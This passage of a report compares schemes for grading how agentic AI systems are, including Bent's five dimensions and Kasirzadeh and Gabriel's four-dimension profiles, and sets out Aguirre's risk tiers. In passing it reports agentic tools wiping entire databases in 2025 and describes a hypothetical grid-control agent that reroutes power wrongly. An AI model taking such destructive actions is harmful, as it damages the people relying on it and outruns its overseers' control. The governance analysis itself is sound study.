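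| Goal-directed behaviour | Forming, understanding and pursuing objectives | An inventory system that reorganises shelves as stock changes | A project assistant that balances deadlines against workload | A teaching system that forms goals such as "develop critical thinking skills" |
| Temporal coherence | Operating consistently over time through memory and awareness of state | A smart home that remembers recent preferences | A personal assistant that keeps context across conversations | A research system that links current experiments to failures from months ago |

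Bent acknowledges that four of these dimensions roughly follow OpenAI's, and adds temporal coherence. Bent also replaces environmental *complexity* with environmental *interaction*, which changes what is graded. Shavit and colleagues grade how complex an environment a system can succeed in. Bent mainly grades the system's repertoire of actions, which is fixed at the threshold level, chosen to suit the context at the intermediate level, and combined in new ways at the advanced level.

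The entry test sets a minimum for environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence, but none for autonomy or learning. A robot vacuum cleaner that can't improve with experience can therefore qualify, and Bent counts it as an agent. Yet Bent excludes static expert systems, which answer specialist questions from a fixed store of rules, partly because they can't learn, although their lack of effect on any environment would have been enough to exclude them. Bent also uses the document classifier to illustrate the threshold level of learning, but says elsewhere that basic classification systems aren't agents.

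Bent scores four systems as an illustration. They include the Smallville characters, which run on language models and live in a simulated town, and a hypothetical research system.

| System | Environmental interaction | Learning and adaptation | Autonomy | Goal-directed behaviour | Temporal coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Threshold | Cannot improve with experience | Intermediate | Threshold | Intermediate |
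| Personal assistant | Intermediate | Threshold | Intermediate | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| Smallville characters | Intermediate to advanced | Intermediate | Intermediate to advanced | Intermediate | Intermediate to advanced |
| Research system | Advanced | Advanced | Advanced | Advanced | Advanced |

Every system in this table dominates the ones above it. That would be very unlikely if the five dimensions were unrelated, so either the dimensions tend to rise together or the examples happen to line up. Bent expects the dimensions to affect one another. For example, better memory supports learning, and a system that understands its environment can work in it with less guidance.

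Ranking the Smallville characters above the personal assistant is debatable. The assistant can arrange real travel and phone real people, while the characters' actions have no effect outside their simulation. Bent mentions the simulation as a limit on their scores, but none of the five dimensions measures how much a system's actions matter to anyone else.

### Adaptation and learning

OpenAI's adaptability and Duke's learning and adaptation overlap only partly. Shavit and colleagues use adaptability to mean how well a system handles something unexpected when it happens. A customer-service representative who deals with an unprecedented request scores well, whether or not they remember it the next day. Shavit and colleagues also list web browsing as a tool that can raise adaptability, and a system that looks up an unfamiliar problem may solve it without learning anything lasting.

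Bent assigns much of this to autonomy instead. Bent calls adaptation "forward-looking" because the system learns from experience to do better in future, and autonomy "immediate" because the system keeps working when a difficulty arises. The representative's quick thinking would then count mostly as autonomy. The two partly overlap in Bent's examples, since the factory controller at the advanced level of autonomy handles new faults by generalising from past experience.

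Bent builds on Russell and Norvig's list of an agent's characteristics but follows Vincent Müller on autonomy, who considers an agent autonomous to the extent that it can act without guidance from others. Bent treats learning as a separate dimension. Raji and Bashir nevertheless list Bent among those who rely on Russell and Norvig's account of autonomy as dependence on one's own learning.

A hypothetical case can help show whether learning makes a system more agentic or only more capable. Two assistants handle refunds for an online shop, with the same model, tools, permissions and records of open cases. In the first week, each settles 80 out of 100 unusual requests correctly. One, Fixed, never changes its methods. The other, Learner, notes which approaches worked and revises its methods accordingly. Three months later, Learner settles 95 out of 100 correctly, and Fixed still settles 80.

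Under OpenAI's scheme, Learner and Fixed score the same in the first week because they cope equally well with the unexpected. Learner later scores higher on adaptability, and also on independent execution because staff have fewer mistakes to correct. Under Bent's scheme, Learner is ahead from the first day, before their results differ, because it scores higher on learning and the same on everything else.

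Now suppose engineers copy Learner after three months and switch off the copy's ability to revise its methods. The copy also settles 95 requests out of 100. Engineers could have produced the same improvement in Fixed by updating it. The 15 extra requests therefore seem to be a matter of capability, because a system that no longer learns can settle them too.

The copy lacks the ability to keep changing its methods without being told how. This ability has a better claim to be part of agenticness. It resembles underspecification in Chan and colleagues' scheme, and it is what Russell and Norvig meant by autonomy. But it is hardly essential. A person who can no longer form lasting memories can still plan an afternoon and carry out the plan, and we would not usually say that they had stopped being an agent. A scheme that counts learning should probably count the ability to revise one's own methods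 and leave the resulting success rate to a measure of performance. Recording this ability separately is also useful in practice, because a safety test of Learner, unlike one of Fixed, may no longer describe the system three months later.

The example had to give both assistants the same records so that they would differ only in learning. In practice, memory and learning are hard to separate. Bent credits the personal assistant with temporal coherence because it remembers its user's preferences, and with threshold-level learning because it can update them. The Smallville characters get an intermediate score for learning because they accumulate and retrieve memories, which is also the basis of their temporal coherence.

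### Temporal coherence in 2025 and 2026

Temporal coherence was already part of the 2025 framework. Shavit and colleagues had described agentic systems as working towards goals over an extended period, but their four components include long time horizons only as one feature of a complex environment. Bent made coherence over time a separate property of the system. One precedent is Russell and Norvig's list of characteristics, which includes persisting over a prolonged period. Bent's levels mostly grade how long a system remembers information and how well it uses it.

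In their 2026 survey, Lassiter and Bent keep the five dimensions but neither restate the entry test nor grade systems at the three levels. They divide each dimension into components and collect ways of testing them. They also take a new definition of temporal coherence from a 2026 paper by S. A. P. McCants, who describes it as the ability to maintain logical consistency through memory, context and intent. This definition shifts the emphasis from remembering to staying consistent. McCants argues that a system needs "anchors" that hold concepts to their established meanings, and that it drifts when its internal logic departs from its established intent.

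One of McCants's measures shows how much this changes the dimension. It represents the system's internal state as a list of numbers and calculates its distance from a fixed reference state. If the reference state is (0, 0) and the current state is (3, 4), the deviation is 5. A system that never left its reference state would have a deviation of 0 and look perfectly coherent, but it would have taken in nothing about its surroundings, so it would fail the 2025 requirement to keep and update a representation of them.

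Learner has the opposite problem, because what it learns can move it away from the reference state. McCants suggests using the speed of the change to tell benign adaptation from dangerous drift. That might catch a sudden breakdown, but Lassiter and Bent describe drift as progressing subtly and being hard to detect. This measure could fail to distinguish a slow decline from slow, useful learning.

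### Where the 2026 survey puts generality and tool use

Lassiter and Bent place generality, the ability to operate across different contexts and tasks, under learning and adaptation. They don't explain why, but it is possibly because Morris and colleagues, whose work they summarise there, include learning new skills among the abilities of a general system. Breadth and learning can occur separately, though. A language model whose training has ended may handle law, cookery and programming without learning anything from its users, while Bent's quality-control system learns continuously within a single job. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid this problem by making generality a separate dimension.

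Lassiter and Bent discuss tool use under three of the five headings. They include it in environmental interaction because tools let a system exchange information with external sources. Under learning and adaptation, they cite a five-level hierarchy of agentic capabilities by Ritchie and colleagues, in which tool use is the lowest level. Under goal-directed behaviour, they list it as one of the resources a system uses to finish a task.

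The same formula, the Tool Dexterity Index, appears under both environmental interaction and goal-directed behaviour. It gives a system 1 point for each optimal use of a tool, subtracts 1 for each misuse and half a point for each time the system ignored a better tool, and divides the total by the number of opportunities. A system that makes eight optimal choices and two misuses in ten opportunities scores (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. If it corrects both mistakes, its score rises to 1, and anyone using the index for both dimensions would report progress on both, though only one ability had improved.

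The other levels of Ritchie and colleagues' hierarchy also cross the boundaries. The second level is planning and forming goals, which sounds like goal-directed behaviour. The fourth includes tracking state across long interactions, which is close to Bent's original description of temporal coherence. Lassiter and Bent file the whole hierarchy under learning and adaptation, but discuss adaptation separately under goal-directed behaviour.

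Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because a system may use a single tool to observe its surroundings, learn from them and reach a goal. High scores on two dimensions may therefore be evidence of the same skill. The five headings make more sense as questions about a system than as a list of separate abilities.

The survey accompanies the Agent Compendium, a public website that organises these evaluation methods under the same five dimensions. Lassiter and Bent plan to keep the site current with an AI-assisted tool that flags new papers for their team to review for relevance and quality. In 2025 Bent had urged researchers to state which dimensions of agenticness they were studying and to what degree. Because each dimension covers so many tests, researchers would also need to name the test they used. Two teams could both report on "learning and adaptation" when one had measured the cost of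 completing a task and the other the range of tasks a system could perform.

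## Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality

In April 2025 Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set out four dimensions with six levels each and used them to score four real systems. The Duke scheme has three levels and the OpenAI scheme has none. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define AI agents as systems that can perform "increasingly complex and impactful goal-directed action across multiple domains, with limited external control". The definition includes all four dimensions: "complex" refers to goal complexity, "impactful" to efficacy, "multiple domains" to generality and "limited external control" to autonomy. An agent in this sense doesn't need humanlike mental states. For example, a robot can cross a room and do a complicated job there without humanlike beliefs about the room.

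*Nature* published a later version as a perspective article in August 2026. That version keeps the four dimensions and scores the same four systems, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026).

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel connect each dimension to a decision that regulators face. A system's autonomy affects how closely people need to supervise it, and its efficacy affects how much harm it could do. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to check that a system is doing what its principal wanted. For example, a long plan full of trade-offs is much harder to judge than an automatic summary, which anyone can compare with one a person wrote. Generality helps determine whether rules for a single sector are enough.

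### From seven definitions to four properties

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel began by looking for what seven published definitions of an agent had in common. Four of these, by Russell and Norvig, Franklin and Graesser, Masterman and colleagues, and Shavit and colleagues, appear earlier in this report. In the other three, Wooldridge (1999) describes computer systems that act autonomously to meet their design objectives, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe entities that accomplish specific tasks by perceiving, planning and acting, and Park and colleagues (2023) describe the Smallville characters, which wake up, cook breakfast and go to work.

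Kasirzadeh and Gabriel find autonomy, efficacy and goals in all seven definitions, and for each property they quote a supporting phrase from nearly every definition. The evidence is weakest for Russell and Norvig, who count anything that senses its environment and acts on it as an agent. As evidence that this definition involves goals, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote its phrase about acting on the environment through effectors (parts such as arms or switches), but the phrase contains no reference to a goal. Other definitions include goals but give little detail about how complex they are. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add the emphasis on complexity themselves, arguing that more capable agents can pursue more complex goals.

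They acknowledge that generality "is not an explicit feature of each definition". They include it because researchers have long been interested in it, especially in discussions of AGI, and because a system's breadth helps in forecasting its effects. They also find traces of it in some definitions. For example, they associate higher generality with Shavit and colleagues' condition that nobody has specified the system's behaviour in advance. But AlphaGo meets this condition, since it learned its strategy partly by playing against itself, and they give it the lowest generality score of their four systems. The case for this dimension therefore depends more on its use in governance than on the seven definitions.

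### Autonomy

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. They adapted their levels of autonomy from the SAE scale for driving automation.

| Level | What the system can do | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0: none | Act only as the principal dictates | Directs everything |
| A.1: restricted | Carry out one automated task | Directly oversees all the other tasks |
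| A.2: partial | Carry out a range of automated tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control at any time |
| A.3: intermediate | Perform most tasks independently | Provides input for critical decisions |
| A.4: high | Perform all tasks in certain circumstances | Oversees the system when those circumstances don't hold |
| A.5: full | Perform all tasks | Nothing |

These levels depend on what counts as a task. If playing Go is one task, AlphaGo seems to belong at A.1. If choosing a move, judging a position and planning ahead are separate tasks, it belongs higher, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put it at A.3. They evidently count the tasks within a system's job, so anyone using the scale needs to define that job before assigning a level. Otherwise a system could score higher on autonomy only because it does more kinds of work, which generality should measure.

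It is also unclear whether "can" refers to ability or permission. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al.) points out that a capable agent still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

At the top level, A.5, the principal has lost control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider this undesirable unless the system's efficacy is wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited and it is robustly aligned (it reliably does what people intend). The *Nature* article reportedly illustrates the danger with an agent that controls a power grid. In the example, the agent could misread a change in voltage and reroute power wrongly several times before its supervisor has understood the first alarm.

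### The efficacy matrix

Efficacy is an agent's ability to perceive and causally affect its environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel base the level of efficacy on how much the agent can change its environment and how much that environment matters for human life and well-being.

They distinguish four degrees of impact. At the lowest, an agent only observes. A minor impact, which they also call "constrained", is usually local and temporary. An intermediate impact is substantial and lasting, and a comprehensive impact approaches full control of the environment.

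The paper also distinguishes three kinds of environment. A simulated environment has controlled boundaries, and people can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent influences the real world only through people who interpret its output and act on it. In a physical environment, the agent handles tangible objects without human help, and people cannot simply reset the results.

| Environment | Only observes | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
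|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't give a formula for this matrix, but its non-zero cells follow a simple one. Number the three degrees of impact above observation from 1 to 3, and do the same for the environments from simulated to physical. Then

efficacy level = impact rank + environment rank − 1.

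For example, an agent with intermediate impact in a physical environment gets 2 + 3 − 1 = 4, which matches E.4. Observation would have an impact rank of 0, so the formula would give levels of 0, 1 and 2 down the first column. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead put 0 in all three cells because an agent that only observes has no direct causal influence anywhere.

The formula gives impact and environment equal weight, because one step up on either adds one level. As a result, comprehensive control of a simulation and constrained action in the physical world both get level E.3. For example, a program that can rewrite an entire video-game world would get the same level as a small robot that pushes boxes in a warehouse. Intermediate impact through human intermediaries also gets E.3.

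Other rules would be just as easy to defend. Multiplying the two ranks gives 3 for the video-game program, 3 for the robot and 4 for the agent that works through people, so the last would rank above the other two. Multiplication also produces the column of zeros without needing an exception. It leaves the order of all the other cells unchanged, so the choice between the two rules only matters for systems at E.3. Raising the physical environment's rank, say from 3 to 5, would change more. Under the additive rule, even a constrained physical agent would then get 1 + 5 − 1 = 5, the level that comprehensive control of the physical world has now.

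The authors concede much of this. They describe the matrix as initial guidance and its values as heuristics for use before deployment. They say the weights of the three environments may need adjusting for particular uses, and that speed of action, scale of impact and reversibility could be added. They want industry practitioners, safety researchers and governance bodies to help refine the matrix.

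Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring impact more precisely with "empowerment", a concept from Klyubin and colleagues (2005) that describes how far an agent's actions can influence what it will later sense. On a scale from 0 to 1, they put the boundary between constrained and intermediate impact at 0.33, and between intermediate and comprehensive impact at 0.67. But an agent can affect other people without influencing its own future inputs. For example, an agent that sends out invoices and never sees the replies has little empowerment through them, even if every recipient pays.

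### Software that acts on money and data

Some of the most important things software agents do don't fit any of the three environments. Suppose an agent transfers money from a real account without asking anyone. The environment isn't simulated, because the money is real, and it isn't mediated, because no human carries out the transfer. It isn't physical either, if physical means tangible objects in material space.

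Kasirzadeh and Gabriel introduce efficacy by contrasting a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes market transactions worth millions of dollars by itself. The first works in a mediated environment, but the matrix has no row for the second. If its impact were intermediate, the second adviser would be at E.3 if counted as mediated and at E.4 if counted as physical.

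Deleting a database raises the same problem. Partnership on AI, an AI policy nonprofit, reports that agentic tools wiped entire databases twice in 2025. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that environments differ in how persistent their states are, whether actions can be reversed, and how those actions affect others. By those criteria, a live database without a backup is more like the physical world than a simulation. A database with a good backup is easier to restore, though, so digital actions wouldn't all belong in the same row.

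They seem to have used their judgement to deal with the gap when they scored Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with tools. They gave it E.3 because it acts mainly through a mediated environment but can also shape the world "more directly" by calling other software. In the matrix, E.3 could mean either intermediate impact in a mediated environment or constrained impact in a physical one, and they don't say which they meant.

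Later authors have mostly avoided the problem by considering only whether a system acts directly. Staufer and colleagues cite Kasirzadeh and Gabriel for their criterion of environmental interaction, but count changes made through software tools as direct interaction with the world. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) adopts all four dimensions and describes efficacy as an agent's ability to interact directly with its environment. The trading program qualifies under both readings. A chatbot that affects the world only by influencing its users would have no efficacy under either, though it can score at least E.2 on the original matrix.

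A fourth row for unmediated digital action would be closer to the original scheme, but its rank isn't obvious. Placing it between mediated and physical action would raise every physical score by one under the additive rule, while ranking it equal to physical action would treat a bank transfer as equivalent to moving an object. It may be better to rank environments by how reversible and how consequential the actions in them are, and to treat separately whether a human carries out the action.

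### Goal complexity

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a goal to a maze, which is more complex when it is larger, has more steps and offers more choices at each junction. They also mention subgoals, competing objectives and constraints. For an office assistant, cancelling a meeting takes one step, but moving it to a time that suits ten people requires a longer plan. Organising a conference involves subgoals such as finding a venue and inviting speakers. If both must come out of one budget, the assistant also has to balance competing objectives. An instruction to avoid school holidays adds a constraint.

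| Level | What the agent can do | Example for an office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| GC.0: none | It pursues no goal, and so isn't an agent | None |
| GC.1: minimal | Pursue a single goal fairly directly | Cancel a meeting |
| GC.2: low | Pursue a single goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Find a new time for ten people |
| GC.3: intermediate | Break a complex goal into subgoals and pursue them fairly directly | Organise a conference whose parts hardly affect one another |
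| GC.4: high | Balance and sequence many subgoals, some of them difficult in themselves | Organise one with a shared budget and competing demands |
| GC.5: unbounded | Do all of this, generate its own goal structures without limit, and interpret underspecified objectives | Work out what "improve our reputation" should mean and set its own projects |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that constraints make a goal more complex, but none of the six levels mentions them. An assistant that can reschedule a meeting only when there are no constraints would get the same level as one that can do it without moving anyone's lunch break.

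The levels also give more weight to the structure of a goal than to its difficulty. AlphaGo gets GC.2 because it pursues one goal, winning, through a complex sequence of moves. But Go has more possible variations than there are atoms in the universe, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call one of the program's most daunting challenges. If complexity depends on the number of possible variations, AlphaGo should score much higher.

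They suggest several ways to measure goal complexity more precisely. One uses hierarchical planning, which divides a broad goal into subgoals and then into actions a system can execute. In the conference example, "hold a conference" would be at the top, "find a venue" in the middle and "email the hotel" at the bottom. An evaluator could then count the plan's layers and examine how they are connected.

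Another way to measure goal complexity is by plan length. An evaluator would find the longest tasks a system can complete reliably, judging length by the time people typically need for comparable tasks. This is easier to apply, but longer tasks don't always have more complex goals. Copying a thousand addresses by hand, for example, takes longer than choosing between two job offers, but the goal is simpler.

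They also mention Kolmogorov complexity, which here would be the length of the shortest possible description of a goal and the conditions for achieving it. This measure would work well for a goal with a long list of constraints, but less well for Go, because a short text can state the rules and the aim of winning even though winning is hard.

Their comparison with computational complexity classes is less helpful. They associate GC.1 with P, the class of problems a computer can solve in a time bounded by some fixed power of the problem's size. They associate both GC.3 and GC.4 with NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP, so putting a goal in NP doesn't show that it is harder than a GC.1 goal, and it can't separate GC.3 from GC.4. They link GC.5 to problems such as undecidable ones, which is a strange way to describe something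 an AI system can do, because no program can solve an undecidable problem in every case.

### Generality

Generality is the ability to work effectively across different roles, contexts and tasks. Morris and colleagues had distinguished narrow systems from general ones, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel wanted a finer scale. At G.0, a system can't perform a task in any domain. At G.1, it masters one task, such as a single game, and at G.2, it masters a set of closely related tasks, such as board games. A system at G.3 works in several domains that need different cognitive abilities, such as linguistic, logical and creative abilities. A system at G.4 works in most human cognitive domains, and one at G.5 works in all of them.

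These levels include competence as well as breadth, since a system has to master its tasks or at least perform them successfully. But the scheme sets no threshold for success. A model that gives useful legal advice half the time might or might not count as working in law, so two people could agree on everything it does and still assign different levels. They would also have to agree on a list of domains before judging whether a system covered the majority. G.4 and G.5 refer only to cognitive tasks, so the scale is of little use for comparing robots whose range is mostly physical.

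Breadth can vary independently of goal complexity. In its account of the *Nature* article, 凤凰网 gives the examples of a system that manages global air traffic, which might have extremely complex goals within a single field, and a simple household assistant, which might help with only basic tasks in many areas of life.

### Overlapping dimensions

Autonomy and efficacy are harder to separate, because the definition of a mediated environment refers to human involvement. An assistant might, for example, prepare payments for a bookkeeper to send. If its developer lets it send them itself, its autonomy rises because it needs less human direction. Its efficacy may rise too, because its environment is no longer mediated, even though the accounts and the sums of money are the same. In Chan and colleagues' scheme, the same change would mainly raise directness of impact.

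This matters for experiments that try to vary one dimension at a time. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition of an agent to study how people assign causal responsibility. The study is meant to vary autonomy while keeping efficacy, goal complexity and generality the same. That is possible if the human stops choosing the actions but still carries them out. If the AI system also carries them out, its efficacy could change under the definitions above.

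Interpreting underspecified objectives fits oddly at the top of the goal complexity scale. A basic chatbot does it whenever a user types "write something nice for my sister's birthday", although it may be unable to plan anything long or difficult. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel may have had much more ambitious objectives in mind, but they don't say so in the level's wording. Because the top level, GC.5, also requires every ability from the lower levels, the chatbot scores lower and gets no credit for handling vague requests. Staufer and colleagues instead put this ability under generality and make it a minimum condition for every agent in their index.

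Setting one's own goals also appears under more than one dimension. It is part of GC.5, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also write in their discussion of generality that more general agents can set and pursue their own objectives across domains. *MI9* (2025), a framework for governing agents while they run, puts creating and redefining goals at the top of a scale within *autonomy*. That placement is defensible because a system that chooses its own goals needs little direction. Still, two evaluators could describe the same behaviour correctly and record it under different dimensions.

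*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) merges autonomy with task complexity by defining an agent's autonomy as the highest task complexity at which it succeeds from start to finish, above a chosen success rate. This gives autonomy a clear measurement but leaves out how much autonomy the agent has in use. A system that could complete a ten-part task alone would score high even if it had much less autonomy in use because its user insisted on approving each part.

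### The four published profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply the scheme to AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5 without tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, and Waymo's self-driving car. They call each set of four levels an "agentic profile".

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A.3: works out and plays its strategy alone, but people start and end games and handle technical problems | E.1: acts only within a simulated game and its rules | GC.2: one goal, a complex sequence of moves | G.1: plays only Go |
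| ChatGPT-3.5 | A.2: produces answers alone, but needs people to start tasks and verify results | E.2: influences what people think and decide, but can't act online or physically | GC.3: responds sensibly to many complicated requests | G.3: handles tasks such as advice and translation |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3: carries out long sequences of actions without direct supervision | E.3: mostly mediated, with some more direct action through software | GC.4: coordinates several objectives over longer sequences | G.3: combines language, computer use and analysis |
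| Waymo | A.4: drives and handles unexpected situations, but may ask for help in unusual cases | E.4: acts physically, with consequences for passengers and other vehicles | GC.4: balances safety, speed and comfort while planning a route and following traffic rules | G.2: handles the tasks involved in driving |

Most of these scores follow from the definitions, but ChatGPT-3.5's goal complexity is debatable. GC.3 requires a system to break a complex goal into subgoals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that ChatGPT-3.5 lacks the active reasoning needed to do this when goals are complex enough, which could justify GC.2. They presumably think it manages moderately complex requests, and the word "complex" is vague enough to include those.

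They assigned the levels themselves, explained each in a sentence or two, and don't report whether other evaluators would assign the same ones. The scores are therefore best read as worked examples, especially for the two language models, which are now several generations old.

The scheme keeps the four levels separate, but it also presents each profile as a four-sided shape on a chart. The shape's area isn't a reliable total because it depends on the order of the axes, so a larger shape doesn't necessarily mean a more agentic system. If the axes are at right angles, the area is half the product of the two sums of levels on opposite axes. With autonomy opposite goal complexity, AlphaGo's area is ½ × (3 + 2) × (1 + 1) = 5. With autonomy opposite generality, the same levels give ½ × (3 + 1) × (1 + 2) = 6.

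### When tools, memory or users change

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect a system's profile to change over time, with different changes raising different dimensions. Suppose a shop's chatbot answers questions about orders, and its developers give it a tool for issuing refunds. Its efficacy rises because it can now change customers' balances itself, not only advise staff to do so. Adding memory would let it follow a complaint for several weeks and so pursue more complex goals. Better reasoning could raise both goal complexity and autonomy by letting it get past obstacles without guidance. Its generality might stay the same, because it still works only for the shop.

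Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also expect access to outside information to raise a system's goal complexity when it lets the system update its picture of the world instead of relying on what it learned in training.

The published profiles of ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet don't isolate the effect of tools, because the models themselves differ. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) takes Claude's higher scores as a sign that tool access can substantially change how people should govern an agent. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attribute the difference in goal complexity to Claude's stronger reasoning. Scoring one model with and without its tools would be a better test.

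They also expect efficacy to increase sharply when a company builds an agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users. The matrix can reflect this only if having more users moves the agent to a higher degree of impact, and they give no rule for when that happens. For example, slightly bad financial advice from a chatbot may have a minor impact if ten people receive it, but the combined effect could be substantial and lasting if a hundred million do, even though the chatbot has no new abilities.

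Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore favour reassessing agents regularly for each deployment. They leave open how much an agent has to change before it counts as a different agent, a problem they compare to one in software licensing.

### What changed by 2026

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's preprint, posted in a single version on 30 April 2025, defined agents as systems that act across "multiple domains". The *Nature* article's definition, as 凤凰网 renders it in Chinese, covers systems that act across "one or more" domains. This is a small but useful correction, because AlphaGo works in a single domain and so arguably wasn't an agent under the earlier wording. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hedged in the preprint by introducing their four examples as agents or "proto-agents".

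The problems with efficacy and goal complexity seem to remain. In 凤凰网's summary, the environments are still simulated, mediated and physical, and GC.5 still includes interpreting instructions that aren't fully specified. The framework is still conceptual and has no quantitative measures ready for use. Researchers still need to test whether each dimension should have six levels, and it is undecided who should draw up the profiles and set the boundaries between levels.

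## Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel keep their four dimensions separate and leave others to decide what should follow from a system's profile. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, has a simpler scheme. He rates a system as strong or weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence, and bases its safety requirements on the number of strong ratings.

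The scheme is part of an argument against building AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. In *Close the Gates*, Aguirre (2024) proposed capping the computation that goes into a neural network, because limits based on a system's capabilities or risks would be complicated to define and apply. That version has a table of 15 human abilities, with agency, planning and self-direction as separate entries. In March 2025 he rewrote the essay, which dates back to November 2023, as *Keep the Future Human*. The rewrite keeps the caps and seems to be the first version to include the three properties.

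In the *Executive summary* of Keep the Future Human, Aguirre defines AGI as a system that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent, meaning that it acts independently, adapts to a wide range of work and is good at tasks that require thinking. The summary objects that the usual phrase, "human-level AI", doesn't specify which humans or which abilities. Aguirre thinks the combination of all three properties makes people as effective as they are, and would allow AI to replace them entirely.

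### What counts as strong

| Property | A system is strong if it ... | Examples | Non-examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | can perform, or "can easily be made to perform", tasks with many steps or complex actions that matter in the real world, without significant human oversight | Self-driving cars, robots, financial trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
| Generality | has a wide scope, performs tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving cars, image generators |
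| Intelligence | matches human experts on the tasks it does best or, if it is a general system, across a broad range of tasks | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and its MuZero learns board games and Atari games without being given the rules.

Aguirre's scheme puts planning and self-direction under autonomy, and the ability to learn new tasks under generality. A car that plans a route to a given address and a system that chooses its own projects can both be strong in autonomy, and the rating doesn't distinguish them. Chan and colleagues grade long-term planning separately, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat setting one's own goals as the highest level of goal complexity.

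MuZero is a surprising example of generality because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the chess network couldn't play an Atari game. The training method is general, but each system it produces is about as narrow as AlphaGo, which Aguirre does call narrow. Anyone applying the criterion has to decide whether to score the method or the trained system.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels of generality combine breadth with competence. Aguirre, like Morris and colleagues, separates the two, but his standard for intelligence is stricter for general systems. Oddly, this means a system can lose its strong rating for intelligence by gaining abilities. A model that matches experts at reading X-rays and can do nothing else is strong in intelligence. If its developers extend it to write letters, translate and give legal advice, all about as well as an average office worker, it becomes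 strong in generality but is no longer strong in intelligence, because it doesn't match experts across a broad range of tasks. It still has only one strong property, even though it reads X-rays as well as before and can do much more.

### Potential as well as present use

Aguirre's criterion includes what a system "can easily be made to perform", so a system's autonomy depends on what it could do after small changes as well as on what it does now. Suppose a hospital uses a capable model to draft letters, each of which a doctor approves, and an online shop lets the same model handle all its correspondence unattended. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would expect the two deployments to have different profiles. Under Aguirre's criterion, both would be strong in autonomy if the hospital could easily remove the approval step.

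Scoring a system by its potential makes sense for someone deciding whether a developer may build or release a model. Aguirre recommends assuming that people will remove any removable safeguard from a widely available model. His criterion also stops a developer from getting a low rating by adding an approval button that customers can switch off. The rating is less useful to someone who wants to know how much supervision a system gets in practice.

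The rating depends heavily on the meaning of "easily", as Aguirre's treatment of GPT-4 shows. He lists GPT-4 as a non-example of strong autonomy. But in his 2024 version he notes that developers can turn language models into agents with "wrappers" (scaffolds), and he cites a paper on AutoGPT, a project that did this with GPT-4. He may have thought that GPT-4 was too unreliable at long tasks even with a scaffold. That would be reasonable, but a rating based on potential can go out of date when somebody else publishes a better scaffold, even if the model hasn't changed.

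### From three properties to five tiers

Three yes-or-no properties give eight combinations. Aguirre sorts them into four risk tiers by counting the strong properties, and adds a fifth tier for systems that use a very large amount of computation. Several tiers require a safety case, a documented argument that a system's risks are acceptably low.

| Tier | Strong properties | Combinations | Requirements for training | Requirements for deployment |
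|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | None | 1 | None | None |
| RT-1 | One | 3 | None | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Two | 3 | Registration with a national authority | A safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | All three | 1 | Advance approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing a limit on the risk of major harm, plus features such as a permanent off-switch |
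| RT-4 | Any, if the system exceeds a computation cap | Not applicable | Ban until an international agreement lifts the cap | The same ban |

The caps for RT-4 are 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations in training and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second when the system runs. The first is about 50 times Aguirre's estimate for GPT-4, and he believed no existing system had reached it. The second addresses speed, a danger that none of the three properties covers. As the 2024 version points out, people can't meaningfully supervise a system that works far faster than they do. Aguirre calls computation a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

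### What equal counting implies

Each property has only two levels, so steps within a property can't be unequal. But counting strong properties still gives each one equal weight. Most comparisons don't depend on that weighting. The eight combinations form 28 pairs, and in 19 of them one combination has all the other's strong properties and at least one more. Of the remaining nine pairs, six tie on the count. In the other three, the count ranks a system with one strong property below a system with the other two.

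Systems with different strengths can tie. Suppose a trading program trades bonds without supervision and does it better than human experts, but can do nothing else. It is strong in autonomy and intelligence. Suppose also that a question-answering system matches experts in most subjects but can't act, and nobody could easily change that. It is strong in generality and intelligence. Both belong in RT-2, with the same registration and audits.

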